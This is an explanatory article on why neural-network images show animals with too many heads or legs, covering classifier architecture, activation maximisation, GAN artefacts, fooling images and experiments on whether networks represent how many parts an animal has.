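# Animals with too many heads or legs: can image networks count?

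## The images and the networks that produce them

Artificial neural networks can sort photographs into categories and produce pictures. The animals in those pictures have often had the wrong number of parts, such as dogs with several heads, ostrich heads without bodies, and a cow standing on both two legs and four. Many people concluded that such networks cannot count and that they recognise an animal as a loose collection of parts. Others blame the procedure that made the pictures, or point to experiments in which networks carried information about number.

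The earliest examples came from attempts to find out what image classifiers had learned. A classifier is a network that assigns each photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. These networks were usually trained on the part of ImageNet used for a yearly competition, about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took such a classifier and computed, for several categories, an image that it gave a high score. Each image combined different aspects of its category. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) later listed what was still wrong with such images. One problem was that recognisable fragments, such as "multiple ostrich heads without bodies, or eyes without faces", recur without joining into a whole.

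In May 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google, wrote the program that became known as DeepDream, which takes a picture and strengthens the patterns in it that a classifier responds to. According to the historian of science Arthur I. Miller, in *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev's first result came from the cat in a photograph of a cat and a beagle. The program turned it into a beast with two sets of eyes on its head and another set on its haunches. A month later, Google's announcement, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), showed composite creatures with labels such as Admiral Dog, Pig-Snail and Dog-Fish. A craze followed, and the art blog Artnome (2018) later described a near-endless supply of everyday snapshots with cat and dog heads sprouting out of them.

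*Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) traces the dogs in DeepDream images to the organisers of the ImageNet competition, who wanted to test fine distinctions as well as coarse ones and included so many breeds that dogs make up 12% of the data. DeepDream produces other structures when it is run on a network that has learned places or cars. The number of breeds explains why the heads are dogs' heads, but not why one body has several.

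Image generators supplied a separate set of examples. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, surveyed generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of generator that Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced two years earlier. Early GANs often produced near-copies of a few pictures. Once researchers had reduced that problem, other faults became the most obvious. The first one Goodfellow described was that GANs trained on small ImageNet pictures "seem to have trouble with counting" and often draw animals with the wrong number of body parts. The sample images also included "Fallout Cow", an animal built as both a quadruped and a biped. Goodfellow gave no error rate and presumed that better network designs could fix many of these faults.

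### How a classifier gets from pixels to a category

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer a filter, which is a small square of weights often three positions wide, slides over the grid. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and sets any negative total to zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write this as

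$$f_{i,j,k}=\max(w_k^{T}x_{i,j},\,0),$$

where $w_k$ stands for the weights of filter number $k$ and $x_{i,j}$ for the patch of input around position $(i,j)$. Each such calculation is a unit, or artificial neuron, and its output says how strongly the filter's pattern is present at that spot. The grid of outputs from one filter is a feature map.

A filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so if a dog moves to the left in the picture, the response moves to the left in the map. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* treats this property and the small size of the filters as the defining features of these networks. Because the weights are shared, a photograph of two dog faces produces two peaks in any map whose filter responds to dog faces. At this stage, the number of faces can still be read from the map.

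The filters come from training rather than from a designer. A program shows the network labelled photographs and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's answers are right. The resulting filters tend to respond to edges and corners in the first layers, to components such as a door or a leaf in the middle layers, and to whole buildings or animals near the end.

Later units can respond to larger things because each one draws on a larger region of the photograph, its receptive field. A three-wide filter in the first layer covers three pixels. A three-wide filter on top of it covers three neighbouring units, and so five pixels. Growth is faster where a layer moves its filter two positions at a time instead of one. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general width as

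$$r_0=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i,$$

with $k_l$ for the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $s_i$ for the size of the steps in layer $i$. For the last feature maps of AlexNet, a well-known network of 2012, the formula gives 195 pixels. For ResNet-50, from 2015, it gives 483, which is more than the whole of a typical input picture. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field carry more weight than those at its edge, however, so a unit that could in principle respond to an entire animal may depend mostly on the middle of it.

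Pooling layers shrink the maps. The most common kind, max pooling, keeps only the largest response in each small window. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues entered GoogLeNet, the best-known source of DeepDream pictures, in the 2014 competition and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). The network reduces an image 224 pixels wide in stages to 1,024 maps, each 7 positions wide.

Networks differ in how they turn their feature maps into category scores. AlexNet ends in fully connected layers. The variant Nguyen and colleagues used has two with 4,096 units each, then a third with 1,000 units, one per category. Each unit in the first of these layers has a separate weight for every position in every feature map, so a beak at the top left can affect it differently from a beak at the bottom right. GoogLeNet instead uses global average pooling, which replaces each 7-by-7 map with its mean.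 A single layer of weights then turns the 1,024 means into 1,000 category scores. Lin and colleagues introduced this pooling and noted that it "sums out the spatial information" and so makes the network less sensitive to shifts of the picture.

Suppose one map responds to dog faces, and a single face produces a response of 9.8 at one of the 49 positions and zero elsewhere. The mean is 0.2. Two such faces give 0.4, whether they are side by side or in opposite corners, but so does one face that excites its unit twice as strongly. The mean therefore rises with the number of faces, but it can't separate number from strength, and it doesn't show which face goes with which body. Some information about arrangement can still survive, because the units in the last maps have wide receptive fields, and the layout of parts within those fields may already have affected how strongly the units respond.

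Discarding position at this point did not reduce accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues found that replacing fully connected layers with averaging improved GoogLeNet's accuracy by about 0.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, Lin and colleagues saw the error rate fall from 10.88% to 10.41%, which they attributed to having fewer weights to overfit. A classifier can evidently name the object in such pictures without a record of where in the last map each response occurred.

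The last layer gives each category a number, called its class score. A final formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

### Images made to excite a unit

The ostrich heads come from activation maximisation, a procedure Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. It changes the picture while holding the network's weights constant, which is the reverse of training.

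A researcher first picks a target in a trained network, say the class score for "ostrich", and starts from an image of random noise. The network processes the noise and returns some low score. A program then computes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel: how much the score would rise if this pixel were slightly redder, or that one slightly darker. It changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. After many rounds the noise has turned into something with ostrich-like features. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, the procedure looks for the image

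$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\bigl(\Phi_{l,j}(x)-R_\theta(x)\bigr).$$

Here $\Phi_{l,j}(x)$ is the response of unit $j$ in layer $l$ to the image $x$, and $R_\theta(x)$ is the regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image looks less like a natural image.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows that without the penalty, optimising for the response alone produces mostly fine-grained noise to which the network happens to respond strongly. Simonyan and colleagues penalised large pixel values. Others penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, blur the image between rounds, or shift it at random by a few pixels. These rules act on texture and contrast, and none of them includes a term for anatomy.

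The result also depends on the target, which can be one unit at one position or a whole feature map. For a feature map, the quantity to maximise is the sum of the responses at all positions. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the probability, since a program can raise the probability of "ostrich" just by making every other category less likely. DeepDream starts from a photograph and targets an entire layer. Mordvintsev and colleagues summed up the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" A cloud that slightly excites the bird units becomes a little more like a bird, which excites them more in the next round.

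An image made this way shows whatever raises the network's response, which may not be the object as a person would define it. When the Google team generated images of dumbbells, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached, probably because the training photographs seldom showed dumbbells without arms.

### Images made to imitate photographs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to raise the discriminator's estimates for its own output. If training reached its ideal end point, generated images would be as varied as the photographs and indistinguishable from them. Goodfellow reports that in practice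 the two networks often cycle without converging.

Diffusion models, which later took over much of image generation, are trained on photographs to which a program has added random noise. The network learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, often guided by a written description. Each step makes the image look more like a photograph. Activation maximisation can also start from noise and refine it gradually, but each of its steps changes the image to increase the target's activation.

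An extra head or leg can therefore have unrelated causes in the two kinds of image, even if the results look equally monstrous. In an optimised image, a second ostrich head may be there because it raised the score and no rule prevented it. Experiments would have to test whether a second head does raise a classifier's confidence. A generator's training does not reward extra heads in this way. Photographs of five-legged cows are very rare, so a discriminator that responded to the fifth leg would push the generator away from drawing it. If the leg appears anyway, either the discriminator did not detect the error or the generator had not learned to avoid it.

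### What "counting" can mean

People who complain that networks cannot count are mixing up three abilities. The first is a sense of approximate number, or numerosity, which lets us see at a glance, without counting, that one flock has about twenty birds and another about forty. The second is telling the exact number of objects, such as seven dogs and not eight. The third, which the monstrous pictures call into question, is getting the part count per animal right, meaning how many heads or legs one individual has.

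A photograph of two dogs in profile, the nearer one partly covering the other, might show two heads and six legs, with the far dog's hindquarters hidden. Estimating the approximate number only requires registering a couple of animals. Counting the dogs exactly requires separating their bodies where they overlap, though counting heads would give the right answer here by luck. Counting each animal's parts requires much more, because each leg has to be matched to the right dog, and the far dog has four legs although only two are visible. The totals of two heads and six legs fit one dog with two heads and six legs as well as they fit two ordinary dogs.

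Training on ImageNet labels does little to teach a classifier to count, because the labels name a category without specifying a number. A photograph of two beagles is as good an example of "beagle" as a photograph of one. Among the pictures that activate the "bell pepper" unit, Nguyen and colleagues found some with one pepper, some with two and some with many. For some objects, a number is part of the definition. Google's DeepDream announcement used a fork, with its two to four tines, to illustrate what a network ought to learn. Having one head is similarly part of the definition of a dog, but a classifier can usually name the breed without using that information.

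There are three views of these strange animals. The first is that a network detects heads, legs and eyes and adds up the evidence without registering how many there are or which animal they belong to. The second is that the repetition comes from how people make the pictures, because a procedure that rewards making an image more ostrich-like will keep adding ostrich heads whatever the network has learned about ostriches. The third is that networks do carry information about number, at least approximately, even when they weren't trained to.

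## The view that networks detect parts without registering how many there are

The case for this view starts from how a classifier responds to pictures of animals with too many parts. Suppose a second pair of fox ears makes a network more confident that a picture shows a fox, and a third pair makes it more confident still. A network that had learned how a fox is built would become less confident, since no fox has six ears. So this network has learned what fox ears look like but not how a fox is built, and it adds to the fox score for every ear it detects.

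Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made roughly this argument in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), two years before they described the headless ostriches. Their examples included an image computed by Simonyan and colleagues, in which a fox's ears recur all over the picture, and one of their own, filled with remote-control buttons. They concluded that networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features "rather than the global structure of objects", but later revised this conclusion.

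The argument requires that extra parts raise the score, and that they would lower it in a network that had learned anatomy. An experiment can check the first claim. The second is an assumption, and a more doubtful one than it looks.

### Removing the copies by hand

The ears in the fox picture are only indirect evidence that repetition raises the score, since Simonyan and colleagues didn't test whether removing some would lower it. Nguyen and colleagues ran that test on pictures they had made with an evolutionary algorithm.

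The classifier was a pretrained AlexNet, whose top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs. The algorithm kept one picture for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. It repeatedly picked one of these pictures, altered it at random and ran AlexNet on the result. If AlexNet's confidence in any category was higher for the altered picture than for the picture kept for that category, the altered picture replaced it.

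The program stored each picture as a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Some of its units compute sine waves, which repeat a motif across the picture, and others compute bell curves, which make the two halves mirror each other. One random change to the network can therefore alter the picture in many places at once, and CPPNs easily produce stripes and grids.

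After 5,000 generations the median confidence across categories was 88%, about what AlexNet gives to real photographs. When the researchers let every pixel change independently, the median was only 22% after 20,000 generations. A person who didn't know the category would not have guessed it from most of the pictures, but a viewer who is told the label can often find a reason for it, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control.

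Many of the pictures repeated one motif. To find out whether the repetition raised AlexNet's confidence or was just what sine waves produce, the researchers erased some of the copies by hand and ran the edited pictures through AlexNet again. Its confidence fell for many of them, though usually only slightly. The researchers did not report the average drop or the number of pictures.

This is better evidence than a strange picture alone, because the researchers changed the number of copies and left most of the picture as it was. AlexNet's confidence in those pictures depended partly on the extra copies. But the evidence applies least to the animals that made these networks notorious, since the algorithm had the most trouble reaching high confidence for dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that AlexNet may have learned dogs and cats more thoroughly because it trained on so many pictures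 of them. They also suggested that a picture full of dog features may raise the scores for both a Blenheim spaniel and a Japanese spaniel, so that neither gets a high probability. If the scores for similar breeds rise together, a second head could leave the probability of each breed about the same.

### Repetition helps only in some places

Ouarti and Carmona (2018), in *Out of the Black Box*, tested repetition more systematically. They used five trained ImageNet classifiers, including GoogLeNet and the much deeper ResNet-152, and three trained networks that find everyday objects in a scene. For each network and each of 20 categories, they cut four photographs into pieces and kept the piece the network gave the highest probability. For the ImageNet classifiers, they pasted this piece, which was 56 pixels wide, onto a black image 224 pixels wide, which has room for 16 copies in a four-by-four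 grid.

Even a single piece gave very different results depending on which square it was in. In GoogLeNet, the probability for the best square was, on average, 60 times that for the worst. In ResNet-152, it was about 2,260 times.

The researchers then had the program add more copies. It put the first one in its best square, then kept adding copies where they raised the probability until no further copy helped. In every network and every category, the final arrangement gave a higher probability than the single copy. The program also ran the search in reverse, adding copies where they lowered the probability, and that worked in every case too. The helpful squares didn't have to touch each other, and the researchers couldn't predict them from how well a single copy did in the same square.

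Ouarti and Carmona applied this to the earlier AlexNet experiment, saying that repeating a pattern raises the probability only if the copies go in the right places. An extra part therefore does not always raise the score, but in every case they tested, it did so in at least one position.

It is less clear how often this happens. The program chose every square for its effect, so a copy placed at random might have either effect. The comparisons also start from a nearly black picture, which gives the network very little to go on. A single piece in its best square produced an average probability of only 1.2% in ResNet-152 and less than 0.5% in the other four ImageNet classifiers. Most of the pieces meant nothing to a human viewer, so the experiment tests repeated fragments in general rather than heads and legs.

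The results don't favour the opposite view either. A network that penalised a second head because dogs have only one would do so wherever the head was placed, but the same extra piece could raise the probability in one square and lower it in another.

### How averaging rewards a second head

The design of many classifiers gives a reason to expect extra parts to raise the score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wrote out the class score for a network that uses global average pooling and then a single layer of weights. If we leave out the constant from the averaging, the score of category $c$ is

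$$S_c=\sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y),$$

where $f_k(x,y)$ is the response in feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects that map to the category. This is a plain sum over positions, with no term that compares one position with another. Where the weight for heads is positive, a second head adds to the score just as the first did.

An illustration with invented numbers makes the effect easier to see. Take a feature map of 7 by 7 positions, in which one head excites 7 positions at strength 7 and the rest stay at zero. The responses add up to 49, so the mean $m$ over the 49 positions is 1. Two heads give a mean of 2, and three give 3. Let the score for "dog" equal the mean, and let there be one rival category whose score is always 0. The softmax then gives "dog" a probability of

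$$p=\frac{e^{m}}{e^{m}+1}.$$

That comes to about 0.73 for one head, 0.88 for two and 0.95 for three.

Max pooling over the whole map instead keeps only the strongest response, which is 7 whether the picture has one head or three. If the weight is 1/7, so that one head still scores 1, the probability stays at 0.73 however many heads there are.

A network could also lower the score for extra heads. Suppose the score is

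$$m-2\max(0,\,m-1).$$

One head now scores 1, two score 0 and three score −1. The term $\max(0,m-1)$ is the output of an ordinary unit that subtracts 1 from the mean and sets any negative result to zero.

| Heads | Probability of "dog" with averaging | With max pooling | With averaging and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

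Nothing about convolutional networks in general rules out a penalty for extra heads. AlexNet could compute one in its fully connected layers, while in GoogLeNet the penalty would have to come from units before the averaging whose receptive fields cover both heads.

The example also helps interpret the small drops in AlexNet's confidence. With averaging, each additional head adds the same amount to the score but less and less to the probability. When the probability is close to 100%, even a large change in the score barely affects it. If a single rival class has a score of 0, for example, lowering the animal's score from 10 to 8 reduces its probability only from 99.995% to 99.97%. A small drop in confidence therefore doesn't prove that the erased copies had contributed little to the score.

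Averaging doesn't fully explain how real networks behave, because Ouarti and Carmona found that GoogLeNet's probabilities differed 60-fold depending on where on the black image a piece was. Part of the reason is probably that GoogLeNet's last maps have one position for every 32 pixels, so pieces 56 pixels apart line up differently with this grid, and pieces at the edge have nothing on one side. The softmax then magnifies the differences. When probabilities are this small, a difference in score of only about 4 produces a 60-fold ratio. Wide receptive fields also allow one copy to change the response to another, which may be how an extra copy can do harm. The extra copy may instead raise a rival category's score more than it raises the correct category's.

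A classifier seems to lose very little accuracy if it ignores repetition at the last step. Zhou and colleagues trained a modified GoogLeNet once with averaging and once with max pooling over the whole map. The averaging version got 35.0% of its first guesses wrong and the max-pooling version 35.6%. They preferred averaging for locating the object in the picture, because an average rises when the network responds to all the informative parts of an object, whereas a maximum needs only one.

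### What a class score leaves out

The argument from fox ears also assumes that a network with a grasp of anatomy would lower the score. This is hard to defend, because a class score serves to compare categories. For a picture of a beagle with two heads, "beagle" is still a better answer than any of the other 999 categories. Similarly, a museum visitor looking at a two-headed calf knows that calves have one head, but has no doubt that it is a calf. The second head is a reason to think that something went wrong with the calf, rather than that it is a different kind of animal or object.

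Nguyen and colleagues made a technical version of this point when explaining why their evolved pictures fooled AlexNet. A classifier is a discriminative model. It learns $p(y\mid X)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $X$, and so divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each category. A region can extend far beyond the photographs in the training set, and a picture deep inside it can get a very high probability without resembling any of them. A generative model that covered images and labels together would also provide $p(X)$, how likely such an image is to occur, which an ordinary classifier does not output. The generative model could give a two-headed beagle a very low $p(X)$ and still label it "beagle".

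If extra heads never lowered a network's score for a category, that would show only that the score does not use the number of heads as evidence against the category. Earlier layers might still represent the number, so the result would not establish that networks detect parts without registering how many there are. Finding out would require measurements inside the network, or tests with scrambled and rearranged objects.

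### Why training may never teach the penalty

A better argument for the view is that ImageNet gives a network almost no reason to learn how many heads an animal has.

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the organisers collected the photographs. The organisers searched the web for each category by name, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained an object of that category. They encouraged the workers to accept pictures "regardless of occlusions, number of objects and clutter". In the average category, a picture contains 1.61 examples of the labelled object.

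The invented example can show what such labels do to a penalty. Replace the 2 in the formula with an adjustable strength $c$, so that the score is $m-c\max(0,m-1)$, and let $c$ start at 2. A photograph of three ordinary dogs has $m=3$, which gives a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27. But the label is "dog", so the training program treats the low probability as an error. The usual measure of error is $L=-\ln p$, which is 1.31 here and would be 0.05 without the penalty. The derivative with respect to $c$ is

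$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}=(1-p)\max(0,\,m-1)\approx 0.73\times 2=1.46.$$

It is positive, so the program reduces the error by making $c$ smaller. A photograph of one dog at $m=1$ does not change $c$, because the penalty term is zero. But if the only head in a close-up excites 14 positions instead of 7, then $m=2$ and the program again makes $c$ smaller.

Training would increase $c$ only if it included pictures with too many heads and a label other than "dog". Photographs of two-headed dogs are extremely rare, and if a web search had found one, the workers would presumably have confirmed that it showed a dog. ImageNet does have a category for dog sleds, and a picture of a sled team contains many dogs' heads under a label that isn't a breed. Training on such pictures might teach a network to lower the score for "husky" when there are many heads. But the network would be learning about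 the number of dogs in the picture, which wouldn't help it with a two-headed dog.

Current networks show no general penalty for repeated objects. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to compare ImageNet classifiers and marked those with five or more examples of one category. They drew one box around each crowd and didn't record the exact number. Of the photographs with a single correct category, 1,931 showed crowds. Nine of the ten networks tested were more accurate on these than on single-category photographs as a whole, by 0.1 to 3.2 percentage points. The tenth was 0.5 points less accurate. This is only a correlation, and things that come in crowds may be easier to recognise for other reasons. It also concerns whole objects rather than parts. Still, it is what one would expect if training had taught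 networks not to lower their confidence when an object is repeated.

Legs are a further difficulty because photographs often hide them. For *Who Left the Dogs Out?* (2020), a study that reconstructs dogs' bodies in three dimensions, annotators marked as many as 20 points on each of 20,580 ImageNet photographs of dogs. Twelve of the points were on the legs. The researchers kept 8,476 photographs after dropping those in which most of the points were invisible or on which the annotators disagreed too much.

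Photographs of other animals have the same problem. In *A Novel Dataset for Keypoint Detection of Quadruped Animals from Images*, Banik, Li and Dong (2021) marked the visible body points on 10,064 photographs, each showing a single four-legged animal. Points on the face and upper body were visible in most of the photographs, but the other points, excluding antlers, were visible in only about 4,000. Legs were also harder to locate when visible. At the middle of three error tolerances, a network trained for the task found visible eyes more than 90% of the time and visible paws between 55% and 62% of the time.

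*PartImageNet* (2021) provides weaker support. He, Yang and colleagues outlined every visible part in about 24,000 ImageNet photographs of single objects. A four-legged animal in full view has seven parts: a head, a body, a tail and four feet. Only about 20% of the photographs had seven or more, but the photographs also include snakes, fish and bottles, which have fewer parts.

During training, a classifier sees many images correctly labeled "dog" in which only two or three legs are visible, so penalizing too few legs would lower its accuracy. When more than four legs are visible, the picture almost always shows more than one dog, and the label is still "dog". To use the rule that no single dog has more than four legs, the classifier would have to match each leg to its dog, and the ImageNet labels don't reward that.

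This explains why a penalty might be missing, but doesn't prove that it is, since networks can learn things their labels don't require. Nguyen and colleagues tried something close to supplying the missing counterexamples. They added 9,000 of their evolved pictures to the training set as an extra category and trained a new network. When they ran the evolutionary algorithm against this network, the median confidence was 12% instead of 88%. But the network had learned to recognise the style of CPPN pictures in general. On the website PicBreeder, people breed such pictures by choosing the ones they like, and many of the results are recognisable objects. The new network put 45 of 70 of these in the extra category too. A classifier trained on pictures of two-headed dogs might likewise learn some quirk of the pictures without learning anything about heads.

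### A proposal to count the parts explicitly

In December 2017 an article on the programmers' site CodeProject named the problem "kitten stew". Its author had looked at images made to activate a classifier's "kitten" unit and found eyes, noses and a few heads, feet and tails mixed at random. The author had also seen a classifier label a regular array of dark dots as a dog with complete certainty, apparently because the dots resembled eyes and noses. According to the article, the problem was that these networks didn't count. A third cat's eye in a picture might mean that there are two cats, but it shouldn't make a network more confident that the picture shows a cat.

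The remedy was to attach a counter to every feature map. The counter marks each position where the response exceeds a threshold and counts the connected patches of marked positions. Standard ways of doing this are very slow on the graphics processors that run neural networks, so the author devised a shortcut. It resembles counting the objects on a table by their silhouettes, seen from table height at one edge. Some objects may stand behind others, so the shortcut counts again from the adjoining side and along both diagonals, then keeps the highest count. The result can still be too low, but the author accepted this because photographs hide parts anyway, and worried much more about counts that were too high.

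Each count then goes to what the article calls a histogram neuron, a short chain of adjustable steps whose output can rise and then fall as the count increases. For puppies' feet, the output should be highest at three or four and become evidence against a puppy at six. This is a trainable version of the penalty in the example with dogs' heads. The author wrote that four viewing directions worked fine in practice but reported no benchmark, so it is unclear whether the counter made any classifier more accurate or harder to fool.

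The design also has a gap, because the counter totals the paws in the picture, while the rule is about the number on one animal. Three cats sitting together may show twelve paws, and the correct label is still "cat". A histogram neuron trained on many such photographs would learn to accept twelve paws, and would then accept them on one cat as well.

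## The view that the repeated heads come from the visualisation method

Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes a unit respond as strongly as possible, and the result need not resemble anything the unit normally responds to. Similarly, an employer who gives job applicants one point for each year of experience would score a 300-year career above any real one, without believing that anyone works that long. A picture full of ostrich heads may also be an extreme case that gets a high "ostrich" score. If so, we could learn little from it about what the network does with an ordinary photograph of an ostrich.

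Optimised images push responses far beyond their usual range. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applied activation maximisation to Stable Diffusion. One of the model's feature maps normally peaks at 3 to 5, but the optimised images drove it to 14.3. These images showed a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. The training pictures that activated the map most strongly were all of animals, including dogs, cats and bears. A jumble of animal parts can therefore appear because the target responds to several kinds of animal. When the researchers used a second network to separate such mixed responses into more specific ones, many of the images became recognisable, including one of a human figure.

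### Why each step adds more heads

An "ostrich" class score is a more specific target, but it also produced repeated heads. Nguyen and colleagues explained that each optimisation step raises the score in two ways: it makes the ostriches already in the picture more vivid, and it starts new fragments elsewhere, such as extra heads. The gradient, the list of derivatives for all the pixels, combines both kinds of change into a single set, so the program can't make one without the other.

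Suppose a picture has room for two heads, with contrasts $a$ and $b$, and the score is $a+b$. At the start, $a=3$ (a rough head) and $b=0.5$ (a faint smudge). The score's derivative with respect to each contrast is 1, so a program that follows the derivatives raises $a$ and $b$ equally. After ten steps of size 1, $a=13$ and $b=10.5$, and the smudge has become a second head. If the score were the larger of the two contrasts instead, only $a$ would grow.

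A regulariser can make the repetition worse. Simonyan and colleagues penalised large pixel values, and a simple version of such a penalty changes the quantity to maximise to

$$a+b-\lambda(a^2+b^2).$$

With $\lambda=0.05$, the maximum is at $a=b=10$, where the score is 20 and the penalty 10. A single head would need a contrast of 20 to reach the same score, and its penalty would be 20. Because the penalty grows with the square of the contrast, two moderately vivid heads are penalised less than one very vivid head.

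The network still matters, because the program adds a second head only if that raises the score. If the network penalised extra heads strongly enough, the gradient would erase the smudge. Repeated heads are therefore some evidence that the class score lacks such a penalty, although earlier layers might still represent the number of heads.

Nguyen and colleagues also suspected that different parts of a picture develop into different versions of the category. The "bell pepper" photographs include red and green peppers, whole and cut open. A "dog" category includes close-ups of faces and whole animals seen from the side. Unless the program is restricted to one version, it may draw a close-up face in one corner and a flank in another.

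### Starting from an average and favouring the centre

Nguyen and colleagues started the program from an average of similar photographs instead of noise, so that it would draw one version at a time. They ran the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a category through a variant of AlexNet and recorded the responses of its second fully connected layer. They then reduced each photograph's responses to two numbers, which placed similar photographs close together on a map, and divided the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel, and began activation maximisation from the blurry result. They called the method multifaceted feature visualisation. Using 1, 50, 100 or 200 photographs worked less well.

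They also introduced centre-biased regularisation, which concentrates changes near the middle of the picture. In preliminary tests, heavy smoothing had produced a single blurry object in the centre, so they made the program start with heavy smoothing and add detail gradually. Over three rounds of 150 steps, it gradually reduces both the smoothing and the size of its changes, so new objects have little chance to appear. It also enlarges the picture between rounds. Another 30 steps sharpen only the centre, and a final 10 even out the sharpness across the picture.

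Centre bias produced "far fewer duplicated fragments", though the researchers judged this by eye and noted that the technique doesn't guarantee a single object. Starting from an average also reduced the repetition, but less. Adding centre bias to the averages didn't improve the results substantially, perhaps because an average of ImageNet photographs usually has one object in the middle already. Starting from an average did add surroundings. With centre bias alone, the program drew a milk can against no particular background, but when it started from an average with a blurry brown area, it drew the can on a table.

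The researchers changed only the procedure and kept the same network. There was then less repetition, which is good evidence that the earlier procedures caused much of it.

However, neither remedy controlled the number of animals. Another test started from single photographs, one of large ostrich heads against a blue sky and one of ostriches on a grassy plain. The program redrew the same type of scene but not the original number of ostriches, and both results showed more than one. When it started from a photograph of a fish and maximised the score for "fishing reel", it added more fish but no reels. The extra fish evidently raised the score, probably because people often photograph reels beside their catch.

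These results show that extra animals can still raise the class score when the picture looks natural. But several whole ostriches on a plain are a normal sight, unlike several heads without bodies. A network could encode that an ostrich has one head and still score a flock higher than a single bird.

### Why the researchers changed their minds

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks learn the global structure of objects, along with details and context. In their earlier paper on fooling AlexNet, the same three researchers had concluded that networks tend not to learn global structure. Their evidence for the new conclusion was that the new images showed whole objects in plausible surroundings. The program had only the starting image, some general rules about smoothness and position, and the gradient of the class score to guide it. If it drew a complete car, some information about how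 a car fits together must have come from the network.

The two sets of images conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The fooling pictures showed that a few features are enough for the network to classify an image with high confidence. The network may still have learned much more about the object, just as a birdwatcher who can identify a species from its call may also know what the bird looks like.

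The obvious reply is that the regulariser made the images coherent. An average of 15 ostrich photographs already contains a bird-sized patch on a grass-coloured background, and centre bias builds in the assumption that pictures have one main object.

Some of the results are hard to explain this way. The program's drawings often didn't follow the outlines in the average, and it drew a cheeseburger and a milk can smaller than their averages suggested. The researchers also grouped the photographs that most strongly activated the "ostrich" unit, whatever their labels. One group consisted mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, but the program still drew ostriches when it started from the average of that group. The shape of the ostriches can't have come from that average, although the general layout might have. The researchers called their observations about the starting images inconclusive.

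### Using an image generator as the regulariser

Later that year, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) tested the reply more directly in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. They replaced the simple rules with an image generator, which turns a list of numbers called a code into a picture. The generator had been trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the responses in one layer of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. Its training also used a discriminator, as in a GAN, to make its pictures more realistic.

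The program no longer changes pixels directly. It changes the code $y$, looks at the picture $G(y)$ that the generator makes from it, and searches for

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y}\bigl(\Phi_h(G(y))-\lambda\lVert y\rVert\bigr),$$

where $\Phi_h$ is the response of the target unit and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a small penalty on large codes. The search can therefore reach only pictures that the generator is able to draw.

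The researchers compared generators trained on codes from different layers, visualising the same network each time. Pictures made with codes from convolutional layers usually contained highly repeated fragments, while those made with codes from fully connected layers were much more coherent. The researchers suggested that each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area, so the program must adjust every area separately, with no information about whether the picture should show "one or four robins". Units in fully connected layers draw on the whole picture, so they can represent the number, position and size of objects. Another explanation the researchers offered is that convolutional codes contain many more numbers and are harder to optimise.

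This comparison supports the view that the procedure causes the repetition, because the program's search method affected whether fragments recurred. The suggestion about number is less well supported, because the researchers inferred it from the layout of the pictures and did not measure whether those layers distinguish one robin from four.

To find out whether the generator supplied the coherence, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new classifier on 2,000 categories. Half were the usual ImageNet categories, and half contained ImageNet photographs cut into quarters and reassembled in random order. They kept the same generator, which had learned from intact photographs. The pictures generated for the cut-up categories showed cut-up objects, while those for the ordinary categories were often coherent, so the generator was not forcing every picture into a coherent whole. In similar tests with altered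 colours and blurred photographs, the pictures again matched what the units had learned.

So the generator did not impose coherence regardless of the target. But the test doesn't show that an ordinary classifier has learned how parts fit together. The new classifier was trained to give cut-up photographs different labels from intact ones, which rewarded learning about arrangement in a way that ImageNet's usual labels don't. Quarters of a photograph are also large, and a generator that can draw misplaced quarters might still tend strongly to draw one head per dog.

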